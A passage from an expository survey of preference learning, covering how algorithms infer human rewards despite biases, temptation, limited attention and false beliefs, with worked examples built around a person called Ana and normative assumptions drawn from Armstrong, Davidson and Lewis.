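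Armstrong's wording fits the evidence better, since even the MIT students ranked related products consistently. People seem to have firm preferences between many options but not all, so a learner has to respect those preferences and construct the rest. The more radical conclusion also raises a familiar difficulty, because if people have no actual preferences to check against, they have no actual meta-preferences either, including about how they want to be modelled.

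If the machine constructs part of a person's true preferences, its designers need a way to tell a good construction from a bad one. Armstrong aimed for an adequate construction and didn't think an optimal one existed. In 2016 he wanted the machine to be conservative and stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about. In 2019 he argued that the many arbitrary choices in the method shouldn't matter much, because strong and general preferences such as "don't kill everyone" would prevent disaster under any version of it.

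That is plausible for outcomes that almost everybody rejects, but some gaps are harder to fill. A commenter who valued conscious happiness said he couldn't tell which physical systems are conscious, so he didn't see how a machine would extend his preference to unfamiliar ones. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this yet. In the discussion of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a participant argued that people who agree about every everyday case can still disagree widely when they extend their values to new ones.

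### Limits on changing what people want

A machine that helps to construct Ana's preferences can also change them in ways that serve its own objective. Kanwal and Tran start from this problem in a paper written for a January 2026 workshop. They propose judging a machine partly by how it changes people over time, and they treat meta-preferences as limits on those changes.

In their model, the state of the world at time t is x_t, the person's preferences are θ_t and the person's beliefs are b_t. The machine takes an action a_t, and m_t is the way in which it presents information and asks questions. All of these affect what comes next:

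(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P( · | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

The machine estimates the person's well-being over the whole course of events and tries to improve it, but it may use only policies that respect five meta-preferences.

| Meta-preference | Limit on the machine |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between the person's wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a set level |
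| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction at the end, looking back, stays below a set level |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences are not expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the machine is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

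Kanwal and Tran give formulas for all but the last of these limits. Their use of the word "meta-preference" is unusual, because the limits come from the designers and the person may never have thought about them. Ana, for example, might want a machine to change her tastes drastically. Kanwal and Tran say that their list reflects normative choices and that other lists are possible.

Some of the limits would permit changes that most people would object to. A machine can reduce the conflict between Ana's wish to exercise and her love of the sofa by making her forget the wish. She would then be as coherent as Frankfurt's willing addict. Under reflective endorsement, she judges the whole course of events by the preferences she has at the end, so she might look back on the change with satisfaction. In 2016 Armstrong listed the similar case of addicts who may prefer to stay addicted, although before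 their addiction they would have preferred never to start.

Bounded influence is what should prevent this. It compares the person's expected preferences under the machine's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d measures the distance between the two. Each Δ(t) must stay below a maximum, and their sum over time must stay within a budget.

Because the budget limits the sum of Δ(t), a lasting change keeps counting against it after the machine has stopped influencing the person. Suppose a training app raises Ana's weight on exercise from 0.4 to 0.5 in a single week and then stops, and the change lasts. Δ(t), the difference between her weight and the baseline, is 0.1 in every later week, so the app would exceed a budget of 1 in the eleventh week. An app that manipulated her by 0.1 for two weeks, with no lasting effect, would use only 0.2. The limit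 on each Δ(t) is supposed to control the speed of change, but it restricts only the distance from the baseline. If the maximum is slightly above 0.1, it allows a shift of 0.1 whether that happens overnight or over a year. Designers could fix both problems by limiting how much change the machine causes from one week to the next.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. If the baseline for Ana is no app, an app that makes her keener to exercise uses up its budget. If the baseline is a good personal trainer who would have raised her weight on exercise to 0.5, an app that leaves her no keener uses up its budget instead.

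Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are already the product of addiction, discrimination or violence. A machine may then need to intervene to preserve the person's agency, they write. It would need a larger budget for some changes than for others, so someone would first have to judge which changes are improvements. They cite earlier work that tried to avoid that judgement by accepting only policies at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, but there might be few other policies that pass it in practice.

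## What algorithms recover when human irrationality is modelled

Philosophers don't agree on what a true preference is, so programmers who want a machine to learn preferences start with their own model of how people make decisions, mistakes included. The program then uses this model to infer the reward function from behaviour. Formally, the programmers choose a planner p, or a family of possible planners, and solve for the reward function R. Most test their methods on simulated people because they already know the simulated person's reward function and can check the program's answer against it.

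### Donuts and a vegetarian café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program in 2015 that takes as input a person's route across a small grid of streets to a place to eat. In its model, the route depends on five things: how much the person likes each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own impatience, and how noisy their choices are. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a donut can be pleasant now and regrettable later. The model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

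In one of their examples, a walker called Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. An identical donut shop was closer to her starting point, so she would have gone there if she had simply wanted a donut. Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1, a donut is worth 6 immediately and −4 one step later, and the café meal is worth nothing immediately and 8 one step later. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps from her starting point, the one on her route is 4 and the café is 6.

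| Where Alice is | Value of a donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 (nearer shop) | 8/8 = 1 |
| At the door of the shop on her route | 6 − 4/2 = 4 | 8/4 = 2 |

Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee the change of mind. Her friend Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*. Beth knows that the short route would end in the donut shop, which makes it worth only 6/5 − 4/6 ≈ 0.5 to her. An 8-step detour that avoids the shop is worth 8/10 = 0.8, so she takes it.

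The program runs this reasoning in reverse. Suppose every value is given except the delayed value of the café, c. Alice sets off for the café only if c/8 is more than 0.7, and gives in at the door only if c/4 is less than 4, so c lies between 5.6 and 16. Without discounting, a donut is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the program infers that Alice prefers the café, even though she ate a donut. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would have to attribute her strange route to chance.

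Other explanations fit too. Alice may not know about the nearer shop, or may like the second one more. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability instead of choosing one.

Evans and his co-authors compared the program with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. This group rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three most likely explanations matched theirs. Finally, 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. In this group, 54 per cent thought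 the walker preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 0.59.

The last result shows that many people don't simply count choices. But the margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, since the judges could all be wrong about the walker. The paper calls for a better standard.

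The program's conclusion about Alice depends on the assumption that her undiscounted values are her preferences and her discounting is a bias. A learner that counted her impatience as part of what she wants could fit the same walk equally well, but it would infer that she was right to buy the donut when she reached the door.

### Learning the planner from examples

A program like this can find only the biases that its designers have thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine meant to help her might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy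 writing it again.

Since nobody has a complete list of biases, Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. The impossibility theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of the method, they also assumed that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They trained the network on 7,000 of these, then held the learned planner fixed and searched for the rewards that would explain the person's behaviour in 1,000 new tasks.

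The other version gives the learner none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The network first imitated a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together until they fitted 8,000 demonstrations.

The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents: a rational one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of the six. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. To score a method, the researchers had a machine plan perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward it collected.

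| What the learner assumes | All twelve demonstrators | Noisy, naive discounter |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Same planner in every task, some rewards known | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Same planner in every task, close to rational | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Same planner in every task | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The network in the bottom row started from random settings instead of from a rational agent, and the rewards it found were almost worthless. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the network that had started close to rational. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the rational demonstrator's actions, against 63.6 per cent for the other network. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this.

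Shah and colleagues concluded that their method loses more from the neural network's imprecision as a planner than it gains from learning the biases. When the demonstrator was rational, a learner with an exact rational planner collected 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that was given some of the rewards.

The detailed results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact rational planner collected 96 to 97 per cent with the two hyperbolic discounters when they made no random errors, but only about 48 per cent when they did. The network that knew some of the rewards collected over 98 per cent with the noisy discounters. Real people make random errors, so the comparison with noise seems more relevant.

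The high scores also don't mean that the learner found all of a person's preferences, because a machine can collect most of the reward by finding the best square and staying there. The paper acknowledges that people may not plan in the same way across tasks. If Ana is patient with her savings but impatient about exercise, a planner learned from her bank account could lead the machine to wrong conclusions about how much she values exercise.

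### Irrational people can be easier to read

Another approach is to ask how much a learner would gain from having exactly the right planner. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) starts from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation to a rational agent. The agent adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow, and takes the highest total. Changing one part of the equation produces a bias. For example, an optimist exaggerates the chances of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person discounts the future too much.

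In their simulations, nearly every type of bias, at some strength, made the rewards *easier* to infer than perfect rationality did, provided that the learner knew the bias. They had expected a rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Random error is the simplest example. Suppose someone's reward for going to the gym is either 1 or 3 higher than for staying on the sofa. A perfectly rational person goes to the gym every evening in both cases, so the learner can't tell how much they prefer it. A noisily rational person with β = 1 goes on 73 per cent of evenings if the difference is 1 and on 95 per cent if it is 3.

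Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulator, using four possible reward functions that weighted speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead did the same unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she left the road to overtake. The learner got about half the information it needed to identify the reward function from the three-step planner's behaviour, and almost none from the seven-step planner's.

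This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed that everyone was noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never noticed a large one further off. The learner then infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

In many of the simulations, however, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But if two options are close in value, a small mistake about the strength of a bias can reverse which one the learner infers is better. For the weak-willed Ana, training has an immediate value of −5, and she acts as if it were worth −2 overall, so she treats the later benefits as worth 3. If she gives later benefits half their value, they are really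 worth 3 ÷ ½ = 6, and she is better off training by 1. If she gives them two-thirds of their value, they are worth only 4.5, and she is better off on the sofa by 0.5.

### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so designers need to know whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the right ones.

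The discouraging theorem covers tasks where the person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Whatever the data, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose rewards the learner would get badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

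The encouraging theorem sets an upper limit on the expected error. If θ\* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the learner's estimate, then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't lead them to choose vanilla. The constant c measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the estimate moves away from the best one.

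The limit is useful only if c is large enough. With a divergence of 0.01 and c = 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is no more than about 0.2. With c = 0.01 the limit is 2, which does not constrain the error for a parameter between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

They add an upper bound on the divergence when the learner misjudges how short-sighted a person is, but this bound can be extremely loose. If a person has two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is below 320.

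The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the learner's model of the players step by step, from a nearly perfect pilot to an imitation of the human players. As the model improved, so did the estimate of the pad's position, and there was no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward.

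In this game, everyone knows that the players are trying to land on the pad. Ana's case is harder. The divergence compares what she does with what the model predicts for someone with her reward function, so the researchers would have to know what she wants before they could measure it. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward function once the learner has the right model, so it doesn't address the older ambiguity between tonight's reward and later benefits.

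Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a less reassuring conclusion in two papers, published in 2023 and 2024, on exactly how a person can depart from the standard models before a learner draws wrong conclusions. If the learner only needs to know which actions are best, it can safely assume noisy rationality for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, even if the probabilities don't fit the formula. In the later paper, they found that when the learner needs to know more than this, even mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function. The weak-willed Ana doesn't meet even the first condition, because she usually stays on the sofa when training would be better for her.

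### Choices made without much attention

Much of the data that companies now use to learn preferences consists of comparisons, in which someone sees two chatbot answers and says which is better. The standard model of these votes is Bradley–Terry, which is noisy rationality with two options. Under this model, a nearly even split means the two answers are nearly equal in value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that votes can also split evenly because people didn't notice an important difference, such as a subtle error in an answer that reads well.

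Xing's model describes each vote by its *log odds*, the logarithm of the probability of choosing the first answer divided by the probability of choosing the second:

log odds = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after careful thought, and β is how much attention the comparison gets. η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. Suppose that 52.5 per cent of people choose the first of two answers, which gives log odds of 0.1. At least three accounts fit:

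| Account | Difference in value, Δ | Attention, β | Default, η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are nearly equal | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first is much better, but few people notice | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The first is much worse, but it is longer | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Xing proves that comparisons can't separate values, attention and defaults, because for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. More votes would only make the 52.5 per cent figure more precise. This is more worrying than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in one respect, because every planner here follows the same reasonable formula.

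Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People hardly notice what makes A better than B or C, but easily see that B is better than C.

| Comparison | Log odds for the better answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A or C | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B or C | 0.5 | 62.2% |

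The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, and the differences between scores have to match these log odds. No scores match them exactly, because A's lead over C would have to be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and is only 0.1. With C fixed at 0 and equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives A about 0.27 and B about 0.33. The learner therefore ranks B first, although A is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons. If every pair got the same attention, all the differences would shrink in proportion and A would still rank first.

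To see whether real votes have this kind of inconsistency, Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds couldn't be explained by giving each model a single score, compared with the 2.5 per cent that chance would produce on average. The difference is statistically significant but small. It may also be unrelated to attention, since the data combine voters with different tastes and questions on different subjects.

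Xing suggests that designers record how long people take and where they look. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in closeness each time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time gave a little (0.035 bits per comparison). Participants varied about sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference.

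Response times are harder to interpret when the true difference between the options is unknown. Someone who takes a long time to choose between two chatbot answers may find them equally good, or may be checking a difference that most people miss. Someone who chooses quickly may see a clear winner or may not care. Response times can separate these cases only if the designers assume something about how people spend their time, and an assumption that holds when people judge tilted bars may not hold when they judge essays.

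### False beliefs and people who are still learning

Beliefs cause the same trouble as attention, because a person's choices depend on what they expect as well as on what they want. Suppose that Ana isn't sure that exercise would do her any good. Training costs her 5 tonight, and she thinks there is a probability q that it will bring a benefit worth b. If she acts as if training were worth −2, then

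−5 + qb = −2

so qb = 3. She may be certain of a benefit worth 3, or think there is an even chance of one worth 6. If exercise is in fact sure to work, she is right to stay at home in the first case and mistaken in the second.

Economists who estimate preferences from a series of choices often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which fixes q. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes in which Gillingham and colleagues used such a model to estimate what drivers want from a car, then calculated the effect of taxing new cars less and petrol more. According to the model, most Danes would be better off, the government would collect more tax, and pollution would fall.

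If drivers underestimate how much petrol they will use, a model that assumes their beliefs are correct will wrongly infer that they care little about running costs. It might still predict sales fairly well, but its conclusions about whether people would be better off would be less reliable. To tell beliefs from wants, researchers need separate evidence about beliefs, such as the coin bets, or the forecasts that DellaVigna and Malmendier collected from gym members.

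A person's beliefs can also change while the learner is observing their choices. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and a learner that treated every early choice as informed would get their tastes wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can infer from a person who improves with experience.

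The first model assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The learner can then identify the person's favourite option by guessing that it is whatever they chose last time. But it can't learn how they feel about the other options. A viewer who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may enjoy all genres equally.

The learner can do better if the person is noisily rational and their estimates of their own rewards become accurate over time, because it can then infer the rewards from how often they choose each option. If a viewer chooses thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.7 more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10) ≈ 1.1 more than documentaries. The viewer's early mistakes matter less as the data accumulate.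 If the viewer learns fast enough, the average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues left some related guarantees as conjectures. A more serious limitation is that some people never get the experience that would correct their estimates. If Ana expects every workout to be miserable, she stays at home and rarely finds out that she is wrong. Her estimate may never become accurate, and a learner that assumes otherwise would treat her mistaken expectation as a preference.

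### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can also reduce the gap between people and the model by changing how people answer. Chan and colleagues suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, since short-sighted behaviour can reveal more about rewards. They didn't test this on real people.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested a similar idea for comparisons in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. They tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to the formula that a learning program assumes: showing people the quantities the formula uses, training them to apply it, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects.

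The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This makes sense when people agree on the goal and only need a consistent way to report it, as in a game with a known score. It is riskier with Ana. If a trainer teaches her to judge an evening by adding up its benefits over the next ten years, her answers will fit a model that doesn't discount the future. The learner will then infer that she prefers the gym, but the trainer will have chosen how much her future should count.

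### Temptation on a platform

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, Ana chooses according to the sum of an option's considered value and how much it tempts her. An algorithm that observes only her evening choices and assumes noisy rationality will recover this sum, and so count temptation as value.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied this problem for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side with different preferences, and the impulsive side can keep the user scrolling when the considered side would rather stop. The platform can see how long the user stays, but a long visit may mean either that the content is good or that it is hard to put down.

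For an invented example, suppose that each video takes up time worth 1 to Ana, and compare two versions of an app.

| Version | Considered value of a video | Videos per visit | What the visit is worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.5 | 2 | 2 × (1.5 − 1) = +1 |
| Hard to put down | 0.8 | 10 | 10 × (0.8 − 1) = −2 |

A company that measured what Ana wants by her viewing time would choose the second version. The learner would infer different preferences if she deleted the app, but to rely on that inference, the designers must again assume that people decide better away from temptation.

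An algorithm that can separate a user's temptations from their values could use this against them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong model a recommender system with varying amounts of information about people's values, biases and behaviour. They conclude that such a system is more dangerous when it has information about people's biases than when it has information about their values. They therefore recommend that machines learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour.

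Suppose that Ana's chance of clicking on a video rises with its value to her plus its pull on her biases. A cooking lesson has a value of 3 and no pull, while a clip designed to make her angry has a value of 1 and a pull of 4. A system built to maximise clicks that models only her values will recommend the lesson, because it can attract her only by offering something she wants. If it also models her biases, it will recommend the clip, which scores 5 against 3. A system that models both but is built to serve her would still recommend the lesson, so the danger comes from combining a model of her biases with the wrong goal.

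Gorman and Armstrong's advice is hard to follow when behaviour is the only evidence, because the methods that correct for a bias must either estimate it or be given it in advance. If a company ran the restaurant program on Alice's walks, it would learn both that she prefers the vegetarian café and how impatient she is. It could then work out that the best time to show her a donut advertisement is just before she passes the shop.

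## Giving a learner the everyday concepts of bias and preference

The programmers had to build into the restaurant program the idea that impatience can lead someone to the wrong place, whereas the people who judged Alice's walk already had that idea. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, although they can't work these out from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner with the same assumptions would use the words "bias" and "preference" much as people do.

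### What a normative assumption does

The first of two posts called *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two decompositions with the same policy. If p(R) = p′(R′), no observation can favour (p, R) or (p′, R′) over the other, so the assumption has to change their probabilities by itself.

Suppose a friend thinks it equally likely that Ana prefers the sofa and that she is weak-willed. The next morning, Ana says that she should have gone to the gym. She might say this because she is weak-willed and regrets staying in, or because she prefers the sofa but wants to sound disciplined. If she would certainly say it in either case, the remark leaves the odds at 1 to 1. A friend who assumes that people usually mean such remarks might multiply the odds that Ana is weak-willed by 9, which makes it 90 per cent likely. Starting with odds of 9 to 1 and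 learning nothing from the remark would give the same result, so the assumption is equivalent to a different prior.

Nothing Ana does could show that 9 was the right factor. According to the post, the assumption is therefore part of the definition of her reward function, and people can only ask whether they find it a good definition.

People's agreement is weaker support for their assumptions than it may seem. Armstrong thinks people interpret one another largely through empathy, by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto the other person. If so, people with similar lives would agree about Ana even if they were all wrong about her, and people with different lives might not agree.

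Joan Miller's 1984 study found that American adults tended to explain what someone had done by the kind of person they were, while Indian adults more often mentioned the person's duties and circumstances. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Miller attributed the difference to contrasting cultural ideas of the person, not to what the two groups knew or had experienced. One neighbour might therefore say that Ana stays in because she is lazy, and see this as a weakness, while another might say that her family expects her at home, and see no mistake.

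Miller also found that the difference grew with age. This suggests that children learn some of these assumptions by hearing adults comment on other people's behaviour, much as a machine might learn from labelled examples.

### Charity

Philosophers tried to state assumptions of this kind long before anyone wanted to program them. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can translate it as "It's raining" only by assuming that the speaker has noticed the rain. If the speaker's beliefs were strange enough, the sentence could mean anything. The interpreter has to infer both meaning and belief from what the speaker says, just as a learner has to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour.

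Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpreters have no alternative, because a creature whose beliefs nearly all came out false would not have recognisable beliefs.

David Lewis's 1974 essay "Radical Interpretation" is closer to the learner's problem because it includes desires. Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and want to know what he believes, wants and means. He proposed six constraints on the answer. Four involve Karl's language, and the other two apply directly to Ana:

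- *Rationalisation*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Charity*: Karl should believe and want what he ought to, which for Lewis meant roughly what we would believe and want in his place.

Together, rationalisation and charity count against the strangest accounts of Ana's behaviour. Rationalisation excludes the account in which she always does what she likes least. It allows the one in which she is fully rational because she wants exactly what she does, but charity counts against that account, since hardly anyone would want to be at the gym only when somebody drives them there.

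Lewis's constraints don't settle the question about Ana. Rationalisation favours the account in which she prefers the sofa, because that gives her a good reason to stay in. Charity favours the account in which she wants to be fit but is weak-willed, if the interpreter would want to be fit in her place. The constraints don't specify how much irrationality the interpreter should accept in order to attribute more familiar desires to her. Lewis also accepted that "what Karl ought to want" is only the interpreter's opinion, and asked whose opinion we would rather use. That is a fair reply from one interpreter, but Miller's results suggest that designers in Chicago and Mysore could follow the same principle and build machines that interpret Ana differently.

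### Taking regret as evidence

*Normative assumptions* tries out a more specific assumption, that feelings and expressions of regret reveal what a person wants. (This is regret in the everyday sense, not the technical one.) In its example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether they are happy with the gift. They say they are happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the phone. Three numbers describe what they may want:

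- *a* is how much more they value the sword than the phone.
- *b* is how much they would rather say "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword.
- *c* is the same for the phone.

The post considers only two planners. One is fully rational, and the other always takes the worse option.

| Planner | What the person's words imply | What the assumption about regret adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | b ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0 | a ≥ 0 |
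| Always takes the worse option | b ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 |

The words alone give the learner no information about *a*, because it has no reason to connect them with the gift. The assumption about regret connects the two, so the learner can conclude that the person prefers the sword. It still can't tell which planner the person has. In the bottom row, the person wanted the sword and wanted to lie about it, but botched the lie.

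The learner can find out more if the person can influence which gift arrives. Someone who tries to get the sword and is then glad to have it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it but is glad to have it looks anti-rational. The learner could still suppose that the person is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, or the reverse, but these mixed planners take longer to describe. After enough variations of the experiment, a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour the planner that is rational throughout. Occam's razor, which failed on its own, becomes useful once the learner has one normative assumption.

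This assumption is often false. Someone who gets a phone from a beloved but formal relative will say they are happy with it even if they aren't. If the learner needs a long list of situations in which to disbelieve people, the explanation that people mean what they say is no longer simple, and Occam's razor no longer helps. One commenter imagined a disorder that makes a person regret every choice, so that their regret would carry no information. Ana may have a mild form of it if she regrets staying on the sofa after an evening in and regrets going to the gym when her legs ache.

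The learner could ask people which expressions of regret are genuine, but it would then have to assume that their answers are correct. Those answers may still be easier to trust than a polite remark about a present.

### Deciding what doesn't matter

The second *Normative assumptions* post, from November 2017, looks for a pattern in people's judgements of rationality. Nobody is shocked by someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. But people call a change of preference irrational when its cause seems irrelevant. The post concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't, or shouldn't, matter.

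The post illustrates this by adding an audience to the cases of the random number and the rude seller. If the organisers broadcast the seller's insults to the world, the buyer's offers might fall just as they do in private. But the post classes the effect of the public insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult as somewhere between a rational response and a bias.

Its explanation is that people tell stories about themselves in which a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, account for most of what they do. A public insult clearly fits such a story, but people treat the effect of a random number in a quiet classroom as a malfunction because the number has no place in the story.

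A commenter pointed out that the *money pump*, a standard argument for calling cyclic preferences irrational, depends on the same judgement. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and can repeat the cycle until their money runs out. But a person who enjoyed the exchanges would only be paying for entertainment. Most people reject that interpretation because of what they know about the kinds of thing people enjoy, which they didn't learn from the trades.

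The post therefore suggests that designers start by teaching a machine to recognise the main emotions and stories. The machine would then study people's answers to questions about their values, and ask its own questions. The post acknowledges that the first step also relies on human labels. It claims that some labels make a better starting point than others, which seems likely, although it gives no experiment to support this.

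### A few examples as a key

In 2020 Armstrong set out a more general version of this plan. It starts with a small collection of labelled examples, which he calls D. An example labelled "bias" might describe a person whose offer depends on a random number. D can also contain general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational, or that they often don't think of options they have never seen. Programmers may unintentionally supply some labels when they correct what look like obvious mistakes in the machine's conclusions.

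The plan then works as follows:

1. The learner generalises from D to three categories, which Armstrong writes as preferences\*, beliefs\* and biases\*. The asterisks are there because the learner's categories may differ from what people mean by these words.
2. It looks for patterns in the person's policy that match each category. Without D, it could still find patterns, for example by looking for the combinations of choices that vary most, but each pattern would typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases.
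3. It reads D′, which is everything else that could help, including psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. Since it now has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can treat much of this as testimony.
4. It uses the testimony to improve its categories, and then applies them to the person.

This plan seems contradictory, because D contains little information and separating preferences from biases may take a great deal. Armstrong answers that D works as a key to D′, which contains most of the information. Without D, a learner can only treat the texts in D′ as more behaviour to predict.

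Suppose Ana writes in her diary, "Stayed in again. Why do I do this?" A learner without D can predict that she writes such lines after evenings on the sofa, but it has no reason to think she regrets the evening rather than simply enjoys writing gloomy sentences. If D contains similar remarks labelled "mistake", the learner can take the entry as evidence about the evening itself. It may then read in a psychology paper that people often misjudge how they will feel, and check whether Ana does.

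*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. A commenter asked whether this method would lead the author, who already understands human concepts, to the right assumptions. The author said no, but he expected it to get much closer than other approaches and thought someone might be able to refine it.

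### When the categories run together

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few examples are enough to make the learner's three categories correspond closely to ours. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories match ours near the examples in D but go wrong further away, because preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate.

Biases have little in common, which is one reason for pessimism. Anchoring can look just like a taste, as in the chocolate auction, but it looks nothing like racial bias or hindsight bias, which makes people think they had predicted an event. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more than they resemble each other. The brain also reuses its machinery. In Armstrong's example, the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust.

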